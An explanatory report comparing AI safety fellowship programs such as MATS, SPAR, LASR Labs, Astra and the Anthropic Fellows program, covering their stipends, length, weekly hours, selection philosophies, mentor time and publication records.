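# Design choices in AI safety fellowship programs and their tradeoffs

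## What an AI safety fellowship is and how the main programs are built

An AI safety fellowship is a fixed-term program in which newcomers to AI safety carry out a research project under an experienced mentor. AI safety is the study of how to keep increasingly capable AI systems from causing serious harm. Some fellows run experiments on AI models, some do mathematics, and others work on law, policy or international agreements. Most programs last two to five months, and most fellows want to start a career in AI safety or move into it from another field. They are often recent graduates, engineers or scientists. Fellows at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) have also included senior government officials and a Nobel Peace Prize nominee, according to its 2026 job advertisement *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*.

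*Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a guide posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, sorts fellowships into part-time, unpaid, online programs and full-time, paid, on-site ones. The part-time programs are easier to enter. By the guide's figures, people who applied to three to five projects had about a 20% chance of getting into the fall 2025 round of SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. MATS, the best-known full-time program, accepted about 5% of applicants for summer 2026. GovAI receives nearly 20,000 applications a year for around 100 places, a rate of about 0.5%.

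Fellowships are easy to confuse with taught courses, hackathons and jobs. A taught course leads students through a set curriculum. ARENA, for instance, is a bootcamp of four to five weeks in London that teaches engineering skills many mentors expect fellows to have already. A hackathon compresses the research process into a few days. A job has an employer, a salary and, usually, no end date a few months away, though the distinction is not entirely clear, since GovAI calls its payment to fellows a salary. MATS also runs a Residency, which *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists at $155,000 to $285,000 a year for 6 to 24 months. Residents pursue their own agendas largely independently, so the Residency is closer to a research job than to a fellowship.

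### One round, from arrival to final talk

The winter 2027 round of MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is a fair example of a full-time fellowship. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, applications closed on 6 September 2026, offers went out in November, and the main phase, which the whole cohort does together, runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027.

MATS places each fellow in a stream, which consists of one or more mentors, their research agenda and the fellows who work on it. Applicants and streams rank each other, and MATS uses both rankings to make each successful applicant a single offer. Fellows then join their streams in Berkeley, California, or London, where MATS provides housing. ERA, a ten-week program in Cambridge, England, instead admits fellows first and then looks for a mentor whose expertise fits the project, according to its *Frequently Asked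 Questions*.

Fellows first settle on a project. At Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, mentors pitch ideas, and fellows choose among them and shape them. GovAI's fellows spend their first two weeks exploring what would be worth doing and the remaining ten doing the work.

After that the weeks look much alike. A MATS fellow can expect at least an hour a week with the mentor, plus messages in between. The mentor is the scientific supervisor: the person who can tell whether an experiment tests what the fellow thinks it tests, or whether somebody published the same idea last year. (GovAI and LASR Labs say "supervisor" for this role. For fellows, SPAR says "mentee" and older MATS documents say "scholar".)

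Most full-time programs also assign each fellow a research manager from the program's own staff. At GovAI, supervisors have the main responsibility for feedback on the fellow's work, while the research manager makes sure that the fellow sets goals and timelines and gets support with the project and job search. A fellow would take a puzzling result to the supervisor, but would more likely hear from the research manager after spending three weeks failing to start. Each manager meets 10 to 15 fellows weekly. The division is looser at ERA, where many research managers are active researchers and comment on the substance of projects that overlap with their expertise.

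Fellows spend most of the rest of the week on their projects. They share an office, eat together, and attend talks and workshops. ERA hosted more than 30 speakers and more than 15 workshops during its eight-week 2025 program, or nearly six events a week.

Fellows have a piece of work due around the middle of the program. MATS fellows traditionally submit a research plan at that point. SPAR requires a midterm report and a final one, according to *Mentor*, a 2025 listing that recruited supervisors for the program. The main phase ends with public presentations. MATS and ERA hold symposiums, SPAR holds a "Demo Day" for AI safety organizations, and AI Safety Camp holds an online conference. ERA also asks for a written output, which can be anything from a policy brief to a code repository.

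Some fellows continue their work in an extension phase. At MATS, this lasts 6 or 12 months and includes a stipend, housing and compute (processors and paid access to AI models for experiments). Fellows need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement to get in. In recent cohorts, about 80% of fellows who applied were accepted.

### Ten programs side by side

The table below gives the terms of ten programs as of December 2026. If a program has not yet published terms for a new round, the entry describes the previous round.

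LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research) puts fellows into teams of three or four, and each team writes one academic-style paper. Nawab (2026), in *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!*, listed an £11,000 stipend for summer 2026. Ogar (2026), in *London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs Winter 2027 (£15,000 stipend)*, and Larkin's directory both list £15,000 for winter 2027. The directory also lists MATS at $1,250 a week, but MATS's own page lists $1,600, which the table uses.

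Pivotal runs for nine weeks in London, in the same shared office as LASR Labs. In its 2026 call, Pivotal offered £6,000 to fellows and £8,000 to senior fellows, plus £2,000 towards housing for those from outside the city. Participants work full-time on independent or joint projects, according to Harvard FAS Career Services' *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow Senior Research Fellow*.

Astra is the fellowship run by Constellation, a research center in Berkeley. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* describes a single block from September 2026 to February 2027. The January 2026 round instead had a three-month main phase followed by a separate three-month extension, according to the timetable in Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*. The stipend figure for Anthropic's program comes from Anthropic's call for the cohorts that started in May and July 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced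 its fellowship as a pilot with a monthly stipend but did not state the amount.

AI Safety Camp teams work under a project lead, who is a mentor only in a loose sense and may be just a year into a PhD or a recent graduate of another fellowship. Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)* lists a commitment of 10 hours a week for team members and at least 10 for leads. The remaining details come from SPAR's spring 2026 call, SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, ERA's *About the Fellowship* and GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*.

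A dash marks a point with no confirmed entry.

| Program and round | Length | Weekly hours | Place | Stipend | Team or individual | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | 40 | Berkeley or London | $1,600 a week, plus housing | Individual; some fellows collaborate within a stream | 6 or 12 months |
| LASR Labs, summer 2026 | 13 weeks | Full-time | London | £11,000 (£15,000 for winter 2027) | Teams of 3–4 | — |
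| SPAR, spring 2026 | 3 months | 5–20 | Remote | None | Fellows join a mentor's project | Possible |
| AI Safety Camp, January–April 2026 | 3 months | About 10 | Remote | None | Teams | Informal: teams may carry on |
| ERA, winter 2027 | 10 weeks | Full-time | Cambridge, UK | £10,000 | Individual; teams on request | 6 months or more for top fellows |
| Pivotal, summer 2026 | 9 weeks | Full-time | London | £6,000 or £8,000 | Either | Up to 6 months |
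| Astra, September 2026 | 5 months | Full-time | Berkeley; some in London | $8,400 a month | Project agreed with the mentor | — |
| Anthropic Fellows, May and July 2026 | 4 months | 40 | Berkeley, London or remote | $3,850 or £2,310 a week | Varies; some past projects by pairs | Possible |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship, September 2026 | Nearly 5 months | — | Berkeley or remote | Monthly sum | — | — |
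| GovAI, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | Full-time | London | £12,000 | Individual | — |

The figures in the stipend column are hard to compare directly because programs differ in whether they also provide housing. In London, GovAI pays fellows £1,000 a week and Anthropic pays £2,310. ERA also pays £1,000 a week, but its fellows have to find and pay for their own rooms, while MATS provides housing on top of the stipend.

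A bigger problem with using the table to judge which design works is that the two unpaid programs are also the two part-time ones, and both are entirely online. If their fellows end up in different careers from MATS fellows, the cause could be the pay, the hours, the remote format, or SPAR's admission of people whom MATS would turn away.

### What a net promoter score measures

Organizers often report how much fellows liked a program as a net promoter score, a measure from market research. They ask each fellow how likely they are to recommend the program, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below. Answers of 7 or 8 count only toward the total number of responses. The score ranges from −100 to 100.

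Suppose ten fellows answer 10, 10, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8, 8, 7 and 5. Six of the ten are at 9 or above and one is at 6 or below, so the score is 60 − 10 = 50. The average answer is 8.4. If the two fellows who answered 8 had answered 9, the average would rise only to 8.6, but the score would rise to 70.

Pivotal's net promoter scores are similarly unstable. Pivotal (2024) reported an average rating of 9.33 out of 10 and a net promoter score of 88, in a year when it hosted 15 fellows. Its 2026 call reported 9.1 and 64, so the net promoter score fell 24 points while the average fell less than a quarter of a point. In a group of 15, one fellow answering 8 instead of 9 lowers the net promoter score by almost 7 points, so a few fellows can account for a drop that large. Pivotal adds that satisfaction scores are easy to game and don't measure research impact.

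### Why one choice eats into another

Organizers can change any feature in the table, and others such as compute and staff support. But most of these draw on the same budget, and many rely on the same few mentors.

GovAI advertised its research manager post at £83,000 to £105,000 a year, about seven to nine times its £12,000 stipend. The manager looks after 10 to 15 fellows in each of two cohorts, so the salary works out to between £2,800 and £5,300 per fellow, though it also pays for help with selection, seminars and events. At the same stipend, a program with £360,000 a year for stipends and management could support 30 fellows with no manager, or 22 fellows and one manager on about £94,000.

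A fellow's compute can cost more than their stipend. Constellation allows up to $15,000 a month in compute for each Astra fellow in empirical research, and the stipend is $8,400 a month. Over five months the two could reach $117,000. AI Safety Camp set out to raise $126,000 for the basic running costs of its whole 12th edition, including organizers' salaries, with at most $1,000 per project for tools and compute. The previous edition had 27 projects. The programs are very different, since the camp's participants are part-time volunteers who work from home, but a funder with around $120,000 does face something like a choice between supporting one Astra fellow and running one edition of the camp.

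Mentor time is harder to buy, because most mentors already have a research job elsewhere. Longer programs, more fellows and closer supervision all require more of it. An hour a week per fellow, the minimum at MATS, adds up to 12 hours over the main phase, and would add up to more than 20 in a five-month program. SPAR's 2025 listing asked mentors for 2 to 10 hours a week. A mentor with four hours a week could see four fellows separately, spend all four hours with one team of four, or take only two fellows and read their drafts properly.

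The programs also share some mentors. Several OpenAI and Anthropic researchers whom Constellation lists as Astra mentors take part through their own companies' fellowships, which Constellation helps run. Adding a fellow to one program may therefore leave another with one less hour of supervision a week.

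## Four views of what a fellowship should do

Every program is short of mentor time, but organizers disagree about how to use it because they disagree about what a fellowship is for. MATS wants the best mentors to spend their time on the most promising people. SPAR and AI Safety Camp want as many people as possible to try research. LASR Labs wants every team to finish a paper. Anthropic, OpenAI and Constellation put fellows close to organizations that might hire them. These are differences of emphasis, since nearly all the programs hope fellows will write papers and all of them want alumni to find work in the field.

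### A few people, chosen carefully

A program's theory of change is its account of how its activities lead to its goal. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, bases MATS's theory of change on the claim that mentor time is the "limiting constraint". A mentor who takes on another fellow usually has less time for their own research, which may also be valuable. MATS also expects impact to be long-tailed, with a small number of fellows accounting for most of what the program achieves. Because a weak fellow would take up mentor time and probably have little impact, MATS would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one.

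The second claim matters because careful selection is worth more when applicants differ more. Suppose ten people apply for two places, and each would do research worth 10 units. Any two of them would contribute 20, so choosing carefully gains nothing. If instead one applicant would do research worth 91 units and the other nine would do 1 unit each, two people picked at random would still contribute 20 on average, but a program that can reliably spot the best applicant would get 92.

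MATS lets mentors make most of the selection decisions because it thinks they can best judge who would contribute to their projects. In winter 2023–24 it accepted 15% of 429 applicants, with individual mentors' acceptance rates ranging from 2.6% to 33%. Most mentors gave applicants demanding questions and tasks. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, went further and put 30 people through a month of remote training that ended in a short research project, and ten of them advanced to the main phase.

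After selecting fellows carefully, MATS tries to remove any other obstacles to their work. Besides the housing, shared office and research managers, MATS (2026) mentions full-time community managers. Mentors also benefit, because they don't have to raise money for an assistant or find the assistant a desk. Ryan Kidd, who helps lead MATS, argues that the realistic alternative for many fellows is to apply for a grant, move to a research hub and hope to find a mentor.

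MATS selects people for depth, breadth, and taste, and tries to develop all three further. Depth is a thorough understanding of one specialist field, with enough technical ability to do new research in it. Breadth is familiarity with the organizations and research agendas of AI safety, knowledge of useful results from different subfields, and the ability to review a literature. Taste is good judgment about which questions to pursue, which assumptions to test, how to measure progress, and when to give up on an idea. It also includes weighing the risk that a safety project will help somebody build more capable AI.

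Fellows in the winter 2023–24 round thought they had improved most in breadth, by 1.93 points on a ten-point scale, followed by depth at 1.53 and taste at 1.35. That fits the common belief that taste takes longest to learn. But self-ratings of taste are hard to interpret, since people with poor research judgment may also be poor at assessing it in themselves.

Selective admission helps only if the program selects for the right thing, and critics doubt that MATS does. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a November 2025 post by Kidd, one commenter thought the typical MATS fellow had got worse, even though the acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. The commenter said that half of the fellows finishing the program could not really explain why AI might threaten human survival, and argued that a more competitive program attracts more people who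 tailor themselves to its tests, which increasingly reward machine learning skill.

Kidd replied that the claim about half the fellows was wrong, and that mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores had risen consistently. Kidd agreed that fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy, but considered that an improvement. Kidd added that MATS had run strategy workshops many times and few fellows had engaged with them. The commenter was not persuaded, arguing that if more mentors want machine learning engineers, mentor ratings will rise as MATS gets better at finding them.

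The commenter seems right on this last point. A coding test can detect part of what MATS calls depth, but it is a poor measure of taste. However, the commenter's evidence is one person's impression from conversations. The two sides mostly disagree about what the field needs, and better measurements of the fellows would only partly settle that.

### Letting many people try

One of the better arguments for a more open program comes from MATS, which wrote in 2023, when explaining its extension phase, that two months is sometimes too short to tell who the truly promising researchers are. If staff and mentors can still be unsure after watching somebody work full-time for two months, they will surely miss good people when judging from an application alone. In the example of the ten applicants, a program that can't identify the best one in advance might do better to give all ten a cheap trial.

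This is roughly what SPAR and AI Safety Camp do. AI Safety Camp describes itself as a learning-by-doing program in which people "try a role" by working on a concrete project. SPAR does not require research experience and reports that many successful fellows had none. Kairos, which runs SPAR, says it wants to strengthen neglected early parts of the path into AI safety.

Participants give up less to try research through SPAR than through MATS. SPAR takes 5 to 20 hours a week, or 65 to 260 hours over three months, compared with 480 hours in the main phase of MATS. Participants can often fit those hours around a degree or a job, so an engineer can find out that research is frustrating and lonely by giving up some evenings and weekends, without resigning and moving to Berkeley.

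It can also require little of senior researchers' time. SPAR looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow, so a MATS fellow can soon become a SPAR mentor. At AI Safety Camp, a project lead proposes a project, interviews potential teammates and then does the research with them, which takes less experience than advising other people on their projects. "We are not competing with other programs for scarce mentor time," AI Safety Camp told potential funders. SPAR could not fully claim this, because its spring 2026 mentors included people from Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, and MATS recruits mentors from both.

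The camp's organizers also argue that fellows in a program built around established mentors mostly work on what those mentors already believe in. AI Safety Camp presents itself as partly an incubator for less popular directions, such as research on whether anyone can control advanced AI at all, and advocacy for slowing AI down. It credits alumni with founding 10 organizations and taking 43 jobs in AI safety.

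AI Safety Camp has quoted a preliminary estimate of $12,000 to $30,000 in funding for each new AI safety researcher it produces. The winter 2027 stipend for one MATS fellow is $19,200 over 12 weeks, before housing and compute, and some fellows might have worked in the field without MATS.

The estimate of $30,000 per new researcher comes from Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp commissioned. In the discussion of the assessment, one calculation converts this to 333 quality-adjusted years of research per million dollars, assuming that each new researcher contributes ten such years. If each contributes three, the total drops to 100. Any such estimate also depends on guessing how many alumni would have entered the field without the camp.

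A more basic worry is that open programs encourage too many people. In 2023, while defending its own program, MATS listed the criticisms that such efforts produce more aspiring researchers than there are jobs or training places, and that they fill the field with naive or deferential opinions. These criticisms apply with more force to programs that admit beginners. Kidd answered in 2025 that grantmakers and later-stage programs can keep their own standards high however many people apply. The critic of MATS's selection objected that some people who fail to get in keep pushing for entry, which makes it harder for everyone to tell good work from work that merely looks good. Kidd said that MATS had raised its bar for four years without feeling much pressure of this kind.

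Kidd's answer may be adequate for the field, but it offers less to participants. Someone who does well in SPAR and then applies to MATS still faces an acceptance rate of about 5%. A part-time trial is also an imperfect test of a full-time career. Eight hours a week may be enough for participants to find out whether they enjoy the reading and coding, but not whether they can stay with a failing project for months.

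### A team with a paper to finish

LASR Labs aims to help newcomers prove to employers that they can do research, a need that careful selection doesn't meet. At the end of the winter 2023–24 round of MATS, more than 60% of fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field. LASR Labs designs its whole program to get each team's paper written and submitted, and contrasts itself with programs built around individual mentorship or open-ended exploration.

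Teamwork is supposed to help in two ways. First, three or four people working for 12 weeks can put 36 to 48 person-weeks into one question, while a fellow working alone has 12. That leaves time for an extra control experiment or a second model. Second, teammates hold one another to account. It is harder to put off a task when a teammate needs the result today than when only a supervisor is waiting for it at a weekly meeting.

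LASR Labs has a good publication record. It reported that four of its five groups in 2023 had papers accepted at workshops or conferences, and that every group in 2024 had submitted one. The program also had three papers in the main conference at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Each accepted paper gives three or four people a publication, although an employer may struggle to tell which of them had the ideas.

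But requiring a paper in 12 weeks favors questions that a team can answer in that time. Another commenter on Kidd's post similarly criticized MATS, saying that researchers tend to drift from the right problem to an easier and "ultimately useless" one. If that happens at MATS, where a fellow can finish with a poster and a half-tested idea, the temptation is presumably stronger in a program that requires a submission.

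LASR Labs says that two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter, and it has participants spend the first week studying and criticizing a handful of possible projects before they join a team. It also acknowledges that learning to recognize a promising project often takes many years. One week can only be a start, so a great deal depends on who chooses the projects that participants consider. Publication does not show that a project was worth choosing, because conference reviewers judge whether a paper is sound and interesting, and a paper can be both without making AI any safer.

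### A long placement near an employer

Anthropic launched its fellowship with mid-career engineers and researchers in mind who were interested in AI safety but unsure how to move into it. Its staff had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year and concluded that, with support, even people new to safety research could speed up the work. The pilot offered 10 to 15 fellows six months of full-time work. The program now lasts four months, and Anthropic says it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025.

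Pay is central to this model because an experienced engineer has more to give up than a student does. The weekly stipend comes to a little over $65,000 across four months, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. The other attraction is working closely with the host's researchers on questions they already care about. Those researchers see how fellows handle months of real work, and they learn more from that than they would from a day of interviews. Anthropic asks for applicants who would be interested in a full-time job at the company, though it doesn't guarantee offers. Constellation expects many Astra fellows to join organizations that take part in the program, and it offers placement services to the rest.

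Constellation also argues that shorter programs often fail to teach strong strategic thinking and "high agency", meaning the ability to take charge of a problem without waiting for instructions. AI safety organizations that work from its offices say they want to hire people with these traits, but Constellation reports that candidates often lack them at the level a full-time job requires, even after an established AI safety program. Astra's strategy and governance stream therefore has fellows spend five months among people who do this work. The stream explicitly welcomes alumni of MATS, ERA and Pivotal, so it is partly a second stage for people who have already completed a fellowship.

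Its best example is AI 2027, a scenario of how advanced AI might develop. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean began writing it with Daniel Kokotajlo during the first round of Astra. The result is impressive, but we can't tell from one success whether the program's length mattered or whether introducing the right people to each other was enough.

OpenAI's fellowship fits this group less neatly. OpenAI describes it as support for independent research by people outside the company and doesn't mention jobs in the announcement. Fellows receive credits for OpenAI's models but no access to internal systems. Anthropic's fellows also work mainly with public tools. Both programs give fellows contact with the company's researchers rather than access to its unreleased technology.

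Critics worry about whose interests such programs serve, because the company chooses the mentors and projects and may later hire the fellows. The commenter who criticized MATS's selection complained that growth in AI safety mostly sends talent to the companies building the most powerful systems, where people come under pressure to understate the danger. Anthropic's program has since strengthened that complaint. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists separate tracks for reinforcement learning, machine learning systems and performance, and AI safety. Skills in the first two are at least as useful for making models more capable as for making them safe.

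In reply to the complaint, Kidd said that safety work inside Anthropic has real value and that more people should do it, while other organizations grow too. Anthropic can add that its fellows aim for public results and that more than 65% of them have published work from the fellowship, which other researchers can build on. That fairly answers the charge that only the company benefits. It doesn't resolve the worry about where fellows go afterwards, although most past fellows have not joined Anthropic.

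All these programs have mainly trained researchers, but Kairos and Constellation argued in 2026 that AI safety is short of capable generalists, such as program managers, chiefs of staff and founders. They said ambitious young people choose research fellowships for the clear path and recognized credential, even when research doesn't suit them. Kairos and Constellation run two of these programs, SPAR and Astra, so they have little reason to exaggerate the problem. They set up a separate residency for generalists, and in autumn 2026 MATS added a track for people who want to found organizations or build the field.

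### Where the disagreement is about facts

MATS and SPAR differ most over whether anyone can recognize the best future researchers from an application. Turning away 95% of applicants is a sensible use of mentors' time if they can recognize them, but otherwise many of the best future researchers are among those turned away. Programs could learn a lot about this by following the careers of applicants they narrowly rejected.

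Another factual question is whether fellows need to be in the same place. The median MATS fellow in winter 2023–24 reported making five professional connections and finding five potential collaborators, and shared meals and housing probably helped. But only five of the 63 fellows were fully remote, far too few for a comparison. Anthropic and OpenAI both accept remote fellows, so not all organizers who can afford an office consider working together in person essential.

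Organizers also differ on whether three months is enough. Anthropic cut its program from six months to four. MATS has kept a main phase of about three months, but it estimates that extensions now account for around 60% of the total time fellows spend in the program. Pivotal, whose main phase lasts nine weeks, also calls extensions a substantial part of what it offers. In practice, both programs treat the main phase as the start of their stronger projects.

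The last question is whether pay changes who applies. In 2023, MATS paid less than its typical fellow could have earned in an industry internship, partly to deter people who were not motivated by safety. Anthropic expected financial support to widen the pool. In a MATS survey of alumni, 35% said they would have participated without pay, but the survey could not include people who stayed away because the stipend was too low. MATS has since raised its stipend, from $5,000 a month in autumn 2026 to $6,400 in winter 2027. Comparing the applicants for those two rounds would be a first test of whether pay matters, but the later round is also two weeks longer and offers some fellows twice the compute budget, which could also affect who applies.

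## How long the program lasts and how many hours a week it takes

The main phase of MATS lasted eight weeks in summer 2023 and will last twelve for fellows who start in January 2027. Other full-time programs run from nine weeks to five months. SPAR and AI Safety Camp run for three months but take only a fraction of the hours each week. Organizers have given reasons for some of these lengths, while others seem to have been set mainly by the calendar.

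### How MATS went from eight weeks to twelve

The table shows how the length of the MATS main phase has changed.

| Round | Main phase | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 10 July – 1 September | 8 weeks |
| Winter 2023–24 | 8 January – 15 March | 10 weeks |
| Summer 2026 | June – August | 12 weeks |
| Autumn 2026 | 28 September – 4 December | 10 weeks |
| Winter 2027 | 19 January – 10 April | 12 weeks |
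| Summer 2027 | 1 June – 20 August | About 12 weeks |

When the main phase first grew, from eight weeks to ten, the whole program shrank from twelve weeks to ten for most fellows. In *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, Rocket, Gil and colleagues describe four weeks of remote study before the eight weeks in Berkeley. By the next winter, MATS had dropped the remote month for everyone except Neel Nanda's fellows and put weekly strategy discussions into the main phase instead. MATS may have lengthened the main phase because it dropped the remote month, but that is a guess. Rocket and colleagues don't include the longer main phase among the four main changes they list between the two rounds.

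The autumn 2026 round reversed the trend, lasting 10 weeks instead of 12. MATS explained this first autumn cohort as part of a move to three cohorts a year to expand capacity, which explains the extra cohort better than its shorter length. The calendar may be the reason it was shorter. A 12-week round starting on 28 September would have ended on 18 December, leaving staff a month, including the holidays, before the winter fellows arrived. Ending on 4 December leaves them more than six weeks, close to the seven weeks between the winter and summer rounds of 2027. Staff also have to start extensions, which MATS says usually begin about two weeks after each main phase.

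It is unclear whether the longer main phase helped. In summer 2023, more fellows named their publication record as a career obstacle at the end of the program than at the start, and the final share was 75%. In the following ten-week round, which had a main phase two weeks longer, the number fell. Rocket and colleagues thought this was because fellows had focused more deliberately on a publishable project instead of repeatedly changing direction. Sixteen of the 23 mentors were also new, so the two rounds differed in much more than length.

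Some mentors were still disappointed after ten weeks. Far fewer mentors than expected felt that the program had advanced their own research agenda. Rocket and colleagues attribute this mainly to first-time mentors, who had hoped for more than was possible in ten weeks.

### Programs of three to five months

LASR Labs has changed less. It ran for 12 weeks in summer 2024 and had grown to 13 weeks by its spring 2025 round. In the winter 2027 timetable, participants compare projects in "week 0" and then have 12 weeks to write and submit the paper, which is as long as the entire 2024 program.

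Anthropic's four-month program is meant to end in a public output, such as a paper submission. In its call for applications due in January 2026, Anthropic reported that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers. The figure of more than 65% mentioned above is for fellows who have published. This is a good record, but the pilot offered fellows six months, so the results may not reflect what they can do in four. The round starting in January 2027 will also last four months, with a somewhat flexible starting date, according to USC Viterbi.

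Constellation argues that Astra should last five months because strategic judgment and initiative take time to develop. This reason concerns the fellow's development more than the paper the fellow writes. It is a reasonable argument, but the current round, the first to run as a single five-month block, doesn't end until February 2027, and OpenAI's first round, which is nearly as long, is also still under way.

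Comparing these programs by their main phases alone can be misleading, because about 75% of MATS fellows continue into an extension after the 12-week main phase, according to MATS. A fellow who gets a six-month extension does almost nine months of research in total, compared with five months at Astra. But MATS fellows can only count on 12 weeks when they start, while Astra fellows can plan for all five months.

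MATS offers experienced researchers a much longer program, a Residency of 6 to 24 months. It is this long because some basic problems, such as how to oversee AI systems whose work humans can no longer review, often take years. MATS also wants residents to be able to take calculated risks "without fear of unconventional outcomes," which implies that researchers in shorter programs have some reason for that fear.

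### What a fixed end date does to a project

Fellows lose some time at the start and end of a program. In the MATS stream run by Anthropic researchers, mentors pitch projects at the start, fellows spend about a week trying them out, and fellows get their assignments in week two. GovAI's fellows explore for two weeks. Fellows usually prepare a talk or poster at the end of a program.

If choosing a project and presenting it take two weeks in total, an eight-week program leaves six weeks for research and a 12-week program leaves ten, so a program that is 50% longer has 67% more research time. In a five-month program of about 22 weeks, those two weeks are only 9% of the total. The real gain in research time is probably smaller, since people tend to take longer to choose a project when they have more time.

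Another way to protect research time is to finish orientation before fellows arrive. In winter 2023–24, Nanda's candidates spent three weeks online on lectures, reading and joint exercises, then two weeks on a research sprint in pairs. The pairs Nanda admitted continued their sprint projects in the main phase, so they reached Berkeley having already done two weeks of work on them. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a mailing-list notice, describes a similar plan for summer 2026, with five weeks online for about 32 candidates. The drawback is that many candidates do the five weeks but don't continue to the main phase, as happened to 20 out of 30 in winter 2023–24.

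The general remote month in summer 2023 worked less well. According to Rocket and colleagues, about a quarter of fellows attended none of the four course discussions, and only about 15% attended all of them. Many mentors set their own reading, and some told fellows to give the course low priority. Most fellows also had a place in the main phase already, whereas Nanda's candidates were still competing for one.

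Conference deadlines are another constraint. The largest machine learning conferences take submissions once a year, in recent years around late January for ICML, in May for NeurIPS and around the end of September for ICLR. If that pattern holds, each of MATS's three annual rounds ends roughly four to eight weeks before one of these deadlines. Fellows with an extension can use the gap to finish a paper, but those without one have to finish it in their own time or leave it to coauthors. LASR Labs partly avoids the problem by accepting a workshop paper or a preprint, which a team can post at any time.

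The end date also influences which questions fellows choose. In *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022), which draws on interviews with the camp's participants and mentors, Charlie Steiner writes that a short program requires easier projects, which exist in most subfields, and that a fixed end date also requires projects of predictable length. This second requirement favors work that resembles engineering over conceptual research, where somebody may flounder for weeks before finding the right question.

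Suppose two projects each take ten weeks on average. One always takes ten, while the other takes four if its main idea works and 16 if it doesn't, with even odds. In a 12-week program, a fellow will always finish the first project but has only a 50% chance of finishing the second. If an unfinished project is worth nothing, the second has to be more than twice as valuable when finished to be the better choice. In a 16-week program, the fellow would finish either one. Unfinished projects are usually worth something, if only for what the fellow learns, so short programs favor safe projects less than this example suggests. The effect is strongest for fellows who need a paper to get a job, as many do.

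Steiner's interviews fit this account. Everyone Steiner asked acknowledged that the camp was fairly short and that they hadn't been as ambitious as possible. They wanted to produce something they could be proud of. Steiner described the camp at the time as about 100 hours of work per team, so the effect is presumably milder in a full-time program. Steiner also doubted that closer supervision would help much, because mentors' ideas also take an unpredictable amount of time.

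The camp's coordinator replied that future editions might specialize in less explored areas, in which case they would probably have to be longer or more intensive. The online edition at the time lasted about five months from first meetings to final presentations, while the 2026 edition lasted three months.

An extension lets fellows take on slower projects. In 2023, Rocket and colleagues expected fellows to use it to write up their work, usually as a first publication, and some fellows get results only during the extension. But MATS grants extensions based on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of work from the main phase. Fellows therefore don't have to finish within 12 weeks, but they do need something promising to show by then. A fellow whose project looked hopeless until month five would struggle to get an extension, even if the project would eventually have gone well.

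Much of this experience dates from 2022 to 2024, when fellows had to write more of their own code. LASR Labs now offers guidance on automating research workflows. If AI tools cut the time needed to run experiments, 12 weeks will be enough for a wider range of projects. The tools may save less time on finding a good question.

### Five hours a week or forty

SPAR lets fellows choose their hours, so that people with jobs or courses can take part. SPAR's website lists a range of 5 to 20 hours a week, though another January 2026 version of its front page goes up to 40. Some people take on several projects at once. On an older site, SPAR said organizers would contact anyone whose accepted projects totaled more than 30 hours a week, to make sure they could keep it up.

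AI Safety Camp expects about ten hours a week from team members. CHIRP, a part-time program in Cambridge, England, that covers AI safety among other causes, asks for at least five. CHIRP reports that its most successful teams tend to include members who can give up to ten. This may be because ten hours is enough to make progress between meetings, or because people who can spare that much time are keener to begin with.

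CHIRP opens with an in-person weekend in which fellows hear supervisors present projects, join a team and hold their first meeting. This makes particular sense for a part-time program, because a team that meets for an hour a week might need a month to get that far. CHIRP's 2026 timetable has only about five weeks between the opening weekend and the end of the research phase, although the same page also describes the project as lasting eight weeks. CHIRP expects a correspondingly modest output of a 3,000-word report.

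Other organizers in Cambridge have tried a full week in person to help independent researchers start projects and write grant proposals. In response to criticism, they agreed that one week couldn't match a longer program such as the MATS extension, but they mainly wanted researchers to meet possible collaborators and planned to continue mentoring them afterwards.

MATS considers part-time work, at 20 hours a week, only for exceptionally strong candidates with other serious responsibilities, and it decides case by case. The stipend falls in proportion, to $800 a week at winter 2027 rates. Fellows who need a J-1 visa can't work part-time from Berkeley, but they can from the UK or remotely. MATS still expects part-time fellows to attend core activities and most organized events, which take a bigger share of a 20-hour week than of a 40-hour one.

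### Counting the hours in a project

The table below converts weekly hours to totals, which are easier to compare. The totals are calculated with "full-time" as 40 hours a week and a three-month program as 13 weeks. The range for a whole SPAR project is based on SPAR's statement that everyone on a project can put in a combined 5 to 100 hours a week.

| Who does the work | Hours a week | Weeks | Total hours |
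|---|---|---|---|
| One SPAR fellow | 5–20 | 13 | 65–260 |
| Everyone on a SPAR project | 5–100 | 13 | 65–1,300 |
| AI Safety Camp team of four | 40 (10 each) | 13 | 520 |
| One MATS fellow, autumn 2026 | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| One MATS fellow, winter 2027 | 40 | 12 | 480 |
| One Anthropic fellow | 40 | About 17 | About 680 |
| One Astra fellow | 40 | About 22 | About 880 |
| LASR Labs team of four, after week 0 | 160 (40 each) | 12 | 1,920 |

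By this count, a camp team of four has slightly more time for its project than a MATS fellow in winter 2027. But overhead takes up a larger share of part-time hours. If each person loses three hours a week to meetings, messages and remembering where they left off, the four camp members have seven hours a week each, or 364 hours in total, while the MATS fellow has 444.

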